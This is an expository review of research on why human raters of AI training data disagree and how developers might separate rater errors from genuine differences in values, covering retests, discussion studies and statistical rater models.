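Groups were less likely to resolve a case when their members blamed the disagreement on vague definitions, contradictory evidence or personal taste. If everyone in a group called the case a matter of taste, the odds of resolving it were about 88% lower than if nobody did, other things being equal. But workers named these causes after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. Disagreements about sarcasm were no harder to resolve than those about people and places. So the outcome of a discussion is an unreliable sign of whether the dispute was about facts or taste.

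The researchers knew the right answer for 25 of the sentences about people and places. Workers became more accurate after discussing these sentences, but not after reconsidering their labels without discussion, even when they could see how others had voted. The groups that did not discuss had only 24 and 26 workers, so the study could have missed small improvements.

Other experiments have found that discussion helps on questions with right answers. *Cicero* (2019) describes a system in which crowdworkers argue in real time. The system raised their average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on a similar task, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems with less interaction. An earlier version of the paper, *Cicero* (2018), reports that accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% on a word-association task.

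Agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. In Schaekermann and colleagues' study, groups whose members thought a case needed more expertise were less likely to agree on the right label. The researchers also offered a bonus if the whole group chose the correct answer, which gave workers a reason to want agreement.

Schaekermann and colleagues tested for groupthink in groups where two workers had disagreed with a third. These groups adopted the majority's view about half the time, which the researchers took as a sign that workers were not blindly following the majority. But the other groups include those that stayed divided, so the result doesn't show how often the third worker persuaded the other two.

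Discussion can also show that raters who gave different answers did not disagree. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators corrected their mistakes and then classified the differences that remained. Some differences were "orthogonal", meaning the annotators gave different answers but considered them all correct. Before this review, annotators had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. With mistakes corrected and orthogonal answers counted as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question.

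Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and annotators accepted that the other interpretation was valid. Only 0% to 9% of disagreements fit none of these categories, usually because one annotator fundamentally rejected another's reading. Raters may therefore dispute each other's judgments much less than their labels suggest. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critique of annotation practice, argues that discussion among local experts can reveal context that a single label omits, for example in judging hate speech in conflict zones.

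### Uncertainty and disagreement

A single score doesn't show how sure a rater is, so Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, asked crowdworkers to mark the range of scores they would accept. Suppose two raters judge a comment's toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. If one marks 0.2 to 0.4 and the other marks 0.6 to 0.8, both are fairly sure and they disagree. If both mark 0.1 to 0.9, they agree but neither is sure.

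Chen and Zhang measure ambiguity by the average width of the ranges, which is 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Wide ranges tend to overlap by chance, so the disagreement measure corrects for width. For two raters, it is the average of

$$\text{width of the other range} - \text{share of one's own range that overlaps it}$$

This gives 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for the raters who are sure and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for those who aren't.

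Chen and Zhang used a different remedy for each problem. They gave raters more context, such as the post that a comment replied to. Separately, they had other workers discuss disputed items and write new guidelines. New raters then judged 50 toxic comments and 50 pairs of words that were more or less similar in meaning.

On the most ambiguous tenth of the items, context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for comments and 21.4% for word pairs. On the most disputed tenth, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for comments and 22.2% for word pairs. Each tenth contained only five items, and extreme items often look less extreme when rated again. But each problem decreased significantly only with the remedy aimed at it, which suggests the remedies had a real effect. When Chen and Zhang applied the guidelines to all the items, they found no significant benefit.

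The new guidelines can reduce disagreement without correcting mistakes. One group wrote that antonyms, such as "light" and "dark", count as similar. Raters who had treated antonyms as dissimilar were wrong only by this new guideline, since the original instructions left the question open. Chen and Zhang told the groups that a guideline only had to settle the disagreement and that there was no single correct answer.

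A narrow range doesn't show that a rater is right, either. Ines is sure that B is correct, so she would probably mark a narrow range and feel no need for more context.

### Why the shares of error differ

The figures from these studies may look comparable because several of them fall between 10% and 25%, but they measure different things.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
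| Weber-Genzel and colleagues | explanations that their authors did not uphold | 11.4% of explanations |
| Weber-Genzel and colleagues | labels for which no author upheld an explanation | 14.7% of labels |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | disputes to which a flawed answer contributed | 14% of coded disputes |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | disputes to which a flawed answer contributed | 24% of coded disputes |

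Weber-Genzel and colleagues took their items from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and Zhang and colleagues coded only pairs on which raters had disagreed. Errors might be more or less common among items that weren't selected for disagreement.

The gap between Zhang and colleagues' two figures also depends on whether they are calculated as shares of disputed pairs or of all pairs. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were in dispute and flawed answers contributed to 14% of those disputes, so flawed answers contributed to disputes in about 5% of all pairs. The same calculation for HelpSteer2 gives about 6%. These rough estimates leave out flawed answers that all the raters missed or all accepted.

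### Correction or persuasion

Annotators may withdraw a label because they have seen a mistake, or because their colleagues' explanations pressured them to agree. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, annotators read each other's explanations for an item while judging their own. The researchers reduced the pressure to conform by hiding names and not asking for a consensus. Annotators also upheld 92 explanations for "neutral" that most of their colleagues rejected. But they could still see which labels were popular, and no comparison group reviewed its labels without the others' explanations, so it is unclear how many withdrawals came from rereading the item.

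People can change their labels a great deal after seeing what others expect. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of conversations about chess puzzles, 12 annotators in training labeled 34 remarks, then revised their labels after seeing a reference. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. The paper warns that the final figure measures how annotators responded to the reference, not whether they would have reached the same labels independently.

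In language inference, a rater persuaded by a good explanation has usually been corrected, since a lowest price doesn't determine the highest one. A change in preference is harder to interpret. Suppose Maya switches from B to A after reading a colleague's comment that tenants want a quick answer. She may have learned something about tenants, or she may not want to be the odd one out, and her new rating would be the same either way.

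Raters may also stand by an explanation that is wrong. If Ines explained that B states the tenant's obligations correctly, she would probably say the same a month later unless she had checked the lease. Her explanation would still be useful because a developer could check it, whereas Maya's would express a taste. Tom would have to make up a reason, and it might sound sensible. The language models produced explanations for nearly every label, which shows how easy it is to give a reason for almost anything.

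All four raters of the lease chose B, so a study of disagreements would have skipped that pair. *Beyond the Keyword* (2026) shows how much such studies can miss. Two annotators had agreed on the labels for 511 of 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed both the agreed and the disputed posts, and changed 120 of the agreed labels, or 23.5%. One author proposed each label before the other checked it, so the first's opinion may have influenced the second. They also judged the labels by the project's guidelines, and the original annotators might have defended some of the labels that the reviewers changed.

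## The same question repeated or reworded

Tom could make up a sensible reason for his click, but he would find it harder to repeat an answer he had forgotten. A rater with a settled view should make the same choice when asked again a week later, when the two answers swap sides, or when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Researchers who repeat a question don't need an answer key or explanations from the raters. The raters also don't see anyone else's opinion, unlike the annotators who reviewed their own labels for Weber-Genzel and colleagues.

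### Answers without a settled opinion

Survey researchers have long run such tests on political questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same questions months apart. In 1964 he reported that on several issues the two sets of answers were only weakly related, as if many people had answered at random. Such people may have no opinion but give an answer anyway, called a non-attitude, to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.

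Other people do care about the question but form their preference while answering it. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in 1995 as the construction of preference. People build a preference from whatever seems relevant at that moment, so a small change in the question can change their answer. For example, they choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

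Non-attitudes and constructed preferences don't fit the division between values and errors. A non-attitude, like Tom's click, contains neither. A constructed preference draws on real values, but which of them count depends on the situation. A rater who likes both warmth and brevity might pick the warm answer after thinking of a grieving friend and the short one after a long day of reading, without making a mistake either time. Even once she knows the facts, she may not have one settled preference, because her choice could depend on the order in which she learned them.

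Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes from training data and interpret constructed preferences cautiously. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

### How often people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw a few facts about each patient, such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six cases, with the patients and facts in a new order. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82.

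In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the three cases where almost everyone agreed. In the three controversial cases, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. People changed their answers more often in cases they found difficult or took longer to decide. Few of the changes look like misclicks. In the second study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

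A person's choices can change while their values stay the same. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes preferences between available actions from preferences between values, such as equality and efficiency. Someone might always care about both waiting time and years gained, but weigh them differently from day to day.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest with chatbot answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

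| First judgment | Comparisons | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are steadier than slight ones. Some of the changes were moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. Because the slight preferences were so unsteady, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where the rater had called one answer much better. This removes some noise but also mild preferences that may be real. About a quarter of the strong preferences had changed too.

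Judgments that don't involve preference can also vary. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again in reverse order, they gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was only a third of a point.

### A weak preference or none

The Bradley-Terry model already predicts that people will sometimes change their minds. Suppose a rater picks her favorite of two answers with probability $p$ each time, and that her choices are independent. The chance that she makes the same choice twice is

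$$P(\text{same}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If $p$ is 0.8, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which matches the rate in the small retest, leaving ties aside. So we would expect 68% agreement if everyone had a moderately strong preference and chose with some noise.

But we would also see 68% if raters had fixed preferences about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Most of the ratings would then be non-attitudes, whereas none are if raters have noisy preferences. Asking a third time would not help, because raters would give three matching answers 52% of the time under both accounts. After ten rounds, though, raters with noisy preferences would have given the same answer every time for about 11% of the pairs, compared with 36% under the coin-toss account. We could therefore distinguish the two accounts with ten sessions like those of Boerstler and colleagues,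 but not with a single retest.

### Similar questions with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score AI answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful requests to an AI are, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to turn each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired requests that had similar lists and that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the usual differences.

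By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent, but neither figure reflects unstable preferences alone.

In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the others, the rater may have given a better answer a higher score. An appendix gives a much higher inconsistency rate, 54.9%, for a pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The 19.9% rate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's average difference of 23.7 points across all the pairs. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 points on average.

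The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request was more harmful by the researchers' own standards. For example, one request was about how a school records grades, and the other was about what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. By our calculation, raters correctly gave the more harmful request a clearly higher score in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings.

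The three pairs with equivalent requests are a better test. Of their 281 paired ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a rater might see a real difference between them.

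Large changes were also more common for some pairs than for others. Ratings changed by more than 30 points 24.2% of the time for the reactor question, 22.2% for a question about finding security flaws in software, and 5.0% for a question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Almost everyone scored the Goldman Sachs question near zero, so those scores had little room to vary.

For the software question, the two wordings had nearly the same average score (48.2 and 49.3) because individual changes canceled out. For the reactor question, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Collecting more ratings would not remove that difference, because the change in wording shifted scores mostly in one direction.

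### The 44 identical repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the request, the answer and the AI model were all identical. This left 44 cases, with differences of 15 to 90 points. They sorted these by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | a friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
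| Constructed preference | 14 | a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as inattention | 4 | a reply that only repeated the question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | a reply agreeing that people who lead insurrections aren't good people | 63, 85 |

A neutral reply about Kanye West can seem balanced or evasive, so the rater may have noticed different qualities each time. But the researchers could not think of a preference that would explain such different scores for a greeting.

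These numbers do not show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers selected cases because the scores differed, so they left out identical repeats that received similar scores. They also inferred the causes from the content of each exchange rather than asking the raters. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They see this as support for their categories, but they had largely assumed it by deciding that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

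Some of the non-attitudes may have been errors. Seven of the eight inconsistencies on factual questions were classified as non-attitudes. In one, a rater scored an accurate answer about whether players may bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find) 89 one time and 15 the other. The rater may have misread the answer once, as Karl did, or learned the rule between the two ratings. If the second score corrected the first, throwing out both would discard the correction. Raters can also change how they use a scale. A rater might give a greeting 50 one time because it is nothing special and 100 another time because nothing is wrong with it, though this does not explain the score of 10.

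### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the labels that developers would use. For this they measured how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a topic, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of the same rater's scores:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of scores within a topic}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the same size}}$$

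They simulated panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. Using only raters with below-median ratios, a severe filter that removes half the raters, changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

The ratio uses different requests on the same topic, so it does not test whether people repeat their answers. Suppose one rater gives every privacy request a 90. Another gives a question about public records a 10 and a request for a stranger's home address a 90. The second rater's ratio is likely to be higher, even though she may just be drawing finer distinctions and might give the same scores next week.

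Raters with low ratios also scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the labels too permissive. But removing the inconsistent raters may also remove a sincere view that fewer requests are harmful. The scale itself could explain some of the link between low ratios and high scores, because scores close to 100 have little room to vary. Dividing by each rater's own variance only partly corrects for this, because a rater who gives nearly every request on the worst topics a 95 and spreads out the other scores will still have low ratios on those topics.

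The simulation also lacks a comparison in which a random half of the raters is removed. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, but panels drawn only from the less consistent half also changed it on 11, so some of these changes may have little to do with consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve such models.

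Developers might also do better to examine the topics that produce erratic scores than to remove raters. The inconsistency ratio varied more between topics than between raters, and rater characteristics such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of the variation.

Repeating questions directly is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers almost at random but not to rank the other raters. If a rater makes the same choice on 14 of 20 repeats, their true consistency rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%.

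### Different readings of "helpful"

Raters can be consistent and still interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If the three rate a response differently, they may seem to have different values when they have only read the word differently. Repeating the question would not reveal this, because each would give the same rating again.

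If raters have different values, a developer might train a system to serve each group differently, but if they have read "helpful" differently, the developer should fix the question, for example by asking separately whether the answer is accurate, complete and clear. To tell which is the case, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the question. They also suggest checking whether particular items work differently for different groups.

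People's judgments can depend on a question's format as well as its wording. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored single answers from 1 to 7 and also chose between pairs of the same answers. The two methods gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of these mismatches were minor, with a tie under one method and a preference under the other. The researchers also collected the scores and choices independently, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between people.

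They noticed that raters tended to reward dense answers when scoring them one at a time but to prefer accurate ones when comparing them. If that pattern is general, the same rater could seem to favor density, like Maya, in one task and accuracy in the other, and a developer who used only one of the tasks would miss the difference.

### Asking for a fact or a verdict

Developers may ask raters for facts and apply the rules themselves, hoping to keep the raters' values out of the labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented rules:

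- An office or school dress code forbade high skin exposure, text or images on clothes, and short shorts or skirts.
- A school meal policy ruled out meals with a lot of sugar, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- An apartment building banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.
- An online forum banned threats, obscene language and negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion.

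The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and recruited 3,373 crowdworkers in all. For every item, 20 people said whether each of the three features was present, without knowing about the rule. The researchers counted a violation if someone marked any feature. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict.

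Logically, both methods should give the same result, but people who marked features produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' labels differed significantly for 37.8% of all meals and for 63.3% of the meals whose features people had disagreed about.

Several results suggest that the method did not cause the gap. People who mark three features have three chances to mark one by mistake, and a single mark counts as a violation, which could inflate the number of violations. But for 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to mark the feature itself. Telling people what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office, did not remove the gap. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether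 people gave their verdict before or after marking the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

Balagopalan and colleagues think people may give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. Suppose a labeler is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should call it short. But if she thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, she should find a violation only when she is at least 75% sure. So she can call the skirt short in one task and find no violation in the other without changing her belief. The researchers note that such people are "not obviously making errors of judgment".

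Models trained on the feature labels also found too many violations, and they predicted people's verdicts less accurately than models trained on verdicts. The loss in accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels or removing 50% to 95% of the training data. This result does not show that the verdicts were right, because a model trained on answers to one question will do worse at predicting answers to another. The researchers leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or begin with a verdict. But a developer who wants to reproduce people's verdicts should ask for verdicts, because a fixed rule applied to people's factual answers leaves out how seriously they take a false accusation.

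### Steady answers that are wrong

Ines would pass every repeat test, because until she checks the lease she will choose answer B whether she sees the question again next week, with the answers in reverse order, or in any fair rewording. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for a valid rating but does not guarantee one.

Even "necessary" may be too strong. If Karl reads answer A properly the second time, he will change his choice, and the new choice is the one to keep. If Tom's cursor always rests on the left, he will look consistent when the answers stay in place and will reverse his choice whenever they swap sides. A developer who swaps the answers and drops everyone who changes their choice would remove Tom's clicks, but would also lose Karl's correction and keep Ines's false belief.

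## Statistical models fitted to many raters

When several people have rated the same items, a developer can compare each rater's answers with the other raters' answers as well as with that rater's own earlier ones. A table with a row for each rater and a column for each item can show that one rater scores everything low, another agrees with nobody, and a few items divide everyone. Statistical models use such patterns to estimate things the table does not contain, such as an item's true label or a rater's error rate. The meaning of these estimates depends on the model's assumptions about disagreement.

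### One true label for each item

The best-known of these models comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often the people who fill in patient records make mistakes, even when nobody knows the patient's true answer. The model assumes that each item has one true label and that each observer has a personal pattern of errors, such as often calling moderate cases mild. It also assumes that, given the true label, observers make their errors independently of one another.

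The raters' error rates and the true labels are both unknown, and each is needed to estimate the other. The software documentation of the data-labeling company Toloka explains how to solve this by alternating between two steps. The first step uses the current error rates to estimate how probable each label is for each item. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. Both steps are repeated until the estimates stop changing much.

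Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first labels an item A and the other two label it B. If both labels are equally common, the odds in favor of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

so the model gives A an 80% chance and overrules the majority. But the 90% is itself an estimate, and it reflects how often the first rater matched the labels that the model found most probable on other items. Raters look reliable when they agree with other raters who look reliable.

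The model therefore treats a mistake that most raters share as the correct answer. All four raters of the lease chose B, so the model would assign B a high probability of being right and slightly raise its estimate of every rater's accuracy, including Tom's. The mirror-image problem from the theory of inferred preferences also applies here, because the model fits equally well if we reverse every true label and turn every 10% error rate into a 90% one. Analysts exclude this version by assuming that raters are usually right, which is sensible but does not come from the table.

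The guide to the statistical software Stan compares raters to diagnostic tests. The comparison works well for the anaesthetists in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, who assess patients' health, because a patient's health does not depend on who assesses it. It works badly for Maya, who likes long answers. If most of her colleagues prefer short ones, the model will give her a high error rate because it has no other way to describe the disagreement.

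### Harsh raters and narrow scales

Scores are also hard to compare across raters, because a 5 from one person may mean the same as a 6 from another. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) applies a remedy from educational testing, where examiners have long differed in the same way. It examines severe raters, who give low scores to everything, and raters with a central tendency, who avoid the ends of the scale.

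Their model, the many-facet Rasch model, gives the log-odds that a rater awards a score of $k$ and not $k-1$:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the output, $\delta$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion (such as coherence), $\rho$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is that rater's own threshold for moving up to score $k$. If one rater's severity is one unit higher than another's, the more severe rater's odds of giving a 6 instead of a 5 are about 2.7 times lower.

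The model can separate a harsh rater from a bad set of outputs only if raters score some of the same outputs. If Karl alone scores one system and Ines alone scores another, low scores from Karl could mean that he is harsh or that the system he scored is bad. Three to five ratings per output help, but not if the raters are split into groups that never score the same outputs.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the model on OpenAI data in which 15 trained raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems, on four 7-point scales. Two systems trained without human feedback had higher average scores than the best RLHF system. After the model adjusted the scores, two RLHF systems ranked first and second, above the human-written summaries. One of them had received scores from an unusually harsh rater who also kept to the middle of the scale.

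The new ranking is uncertain, though. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each source because the data held too little information to estimate one model for all the sources. Scores from separate fits may not share a zero point, so comparing them across sources is risky. Many summaries also had only one rater, and the paper presents its results as a proof of concept.

Severity can reflect a rater's standards as well as habit. A rater who marks down every summary containing an invented detail will look severe if most summaries contain one. Adjusting for severity would then remove part of a standard the developer may want to keep.

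### A separate scale for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, makes a similar correction to the output of a reward model. His data include the 100-point scores in PRISM. The reward model gives each answer one score $r$, and a straight line converts it into the score that rater $j$ would give:

$$s_j = \alpha_j\,r + \beta_j$$

The offset $\beta_j$ is the rater's baseline, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is how many points the rater adds for each unit of reward. With only a handful of ratings, someone can look unusual by chance, so the method moves each estimate toward the average. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of

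$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much raters really differ and $V$ how uncertain this rater's estimate is. If the two are equal, the weight is one half, and a rater whose baseline seems to be 20 points above average is treated as 10 points above.

Across 1,394 PRISM raters, this reduced the typical error in predicting scores not used in the fitting from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58%. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which account for some people giving higher scores than others. Adjusting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for the slopes alone. Part of the gain remained even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers.

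The adjustment doesn't change which answer the model predicts a rater will prefer, because a rising straight line keeps scores in the same order. The model predicted the preferred answer correctly in 68.34% of pairs both before and after the adjustment. On MultiPref preferences, the error fell by only 0.47%. Since the method ranks the answers identically for everyone, it can't represent a difference in taste between Maya and Ines.

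Raj attributes the differences in slope on PRISM mainly to raters' values, because the differences are large compared with the noise in each person's ratings. But a lasting habit of using the ends of the scale would also produce differences that are large relative to that noise. Pulling raters toward the average made predictions worse for 28.1% of them, and the pull is strongest for people with few ratings. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where unusual views matter.

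### Shared truth and individual truth

The models so far assume that raters are all trying to measure the same thing. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to test that assumption. They divide the variation in labels into four parts:

- **Item difficulty:** some items confuse everyone, such as a sentence about a bird in a cage that can talk.
- **Rater bias:** a person may have a lasting tendency to err, for example from lack of expertise.
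- **Situational noise:** the same person may slip when tired or distracted.
- **Relational alignment:** some pairs of raters read items alike, and others don't.

If there is a shared truth, item $j$ has one correct label, $\mu_j$, for everyone. If truth is individual, rater $i$ has a personal version:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in interpretation. Suppose one rater always calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. With a shared truth, one of them is wrong every time, but with individual truths, neither ever is. Raters can still make mistakes under individual truth, by giving a label that does not match their own reading.

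Chew and colleagues applied both ideas to 500 language-inference items from Weber-Genzel and colleagues. Four annotators had labeled the items, explained their labels, and later judged all the explanations. For shared truth, Chew and colleagues took the label whose explanations received the most approval as correct and counted any other label as an error. For individual truth, they counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected their own explanation. A third model, the diagnostic, predicted whether a given judge would accept a given annotator's explanation.

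The table shows how much each source of variation mattered, measured as a standard deviation in log-odds. A value of 1.19 means that a person one standard deviation above average has about 3.3 times the average odds of an error.

| Source of variation | Errors under shared truth | Errors under individual truth | Acceptance of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Person who gave the label | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
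| Person who judged it | | | 1.08 |
| Particular pair of people | | | 0.48 |

Rater errors seem to depend mostly on the item when they are measured against one true answer shared by all raters, but almost entirely on the rater when they are measured against each rater's own true answer.

Ambiguous items, where annotators had accepted more than one label, had about nine times the odds of a shared-truth error but about two-thirds the odds of an individual-truth error. Chew and colleagues suggest that people find their own reading coherent even when others disagree. But both results follow partly from how ambiguity is defined. Annotators have more room to differ from the most popular label when an item has several accepted labels, and an annotator who upholds a minority label makes the item count as ambiguous.

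The diagnostic is meant to show which kind of truth suits a task. If acceptance depends mostly on the item, the annotators probably share one truth and find the same cases hard. If it depends mostly on who gave the label and on the particular pair, they probably have different but consistent interpretations. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truth describes these data better.

By their own rule, the evidence is mixed. The variance between items (0.94) was much larger than the variance between labelers (0.02) or between pairs (0.23). The variance between judges was the largest (1.16), which shows that some were stricter than others but not that they read the items differently. The pairs also include annotators judging their own explanations, and people may be kinder to their own. The figures for labelers, judges and pairs are all very uncertain because there were only four annotators.

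The evidence for situational noise is weaker still, because no rater labeled the same item twice. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label for error in two ways and treated the two scores as repeated measurements. In the second scoring, a label that differed from the shared truth counted as correct if the rater had rejected the explanation.

Even a larger study that fixed these problems might not answer the main question. Chew and colleagues point out that two raters may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut, such as counting the words two sentences have in common, or because they learned from the same examples. They describe a strong pair effect as evidence, but not proof, of different valid readings.

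### Hidden context and the Borda count

Most reward models do not take the rater's identity as an input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but is missing from the model's input. This can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or a passing lapse in judgment, so the term covers both values and errors.

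Standard Bradley-Terry training provably combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model, and every pair of answers compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers, regardless of how strongly raters prefer one answer to another.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80% of users, and the answers have these values:

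| Answer about | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% |
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 40% |

The grant answer has the highest average value, but the reward model ranks it last. If it were worth 2,000 to the low-income students instead of 20, the last column would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons of this kind, no matter how many there are. They don't claim that average value is always the better guide, since it can let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everyone.

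The two rankings agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Careless slips may come close to meeting this condition, but Ines's trust in confident prose doesn't meet it, because it favors some answers over others.

Raters who understand the rule also have a reason to misreport their preferences, which can produce ratings that are neither honest nor mistaken. A low-income student could help the grant answer by claiming to prefer campus visits to essay tips, because essay tips are the grant answer's strongest rival and would then win fewer comparisons.

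Pooling ratings can cause problems even when every rater follows instructions. Anthropic asked some raters to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these ratings and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, the model trained on the helpfulness ratings 52.4%, and the model trained on both 25.1%. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose reward models that predict a spread of ratings.

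Pooling raters' choices can also produce something none of them wants. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated one rater who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. A system that treated their choices as one person's learned to serve lukewarm coffee. They also simulated one rater who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones, and a language model trained on both raters' choices wrote many medium-length sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee raters without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed with the language model.

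### Three raters who always dissent

Even a developer who knows who gave each rating may not be able to tell a different standard from an error. Suppose ten raters compare 20 pairs of answers to tenants' questions. One answer in each pair is direct, and the other tells the tenant to see a lawyer. Seven raters always choose the direct answer and three always choose the other. At least three accounts explain this:

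| Account | The seven | The three | Labels explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truth, majority right | always right | always wrong | 200 of 200 |
| One truth, minority right | always wrong | always right | 200 of 200 |
| Two standards | right by their own standard | right by their own standard | 200 of 200 |

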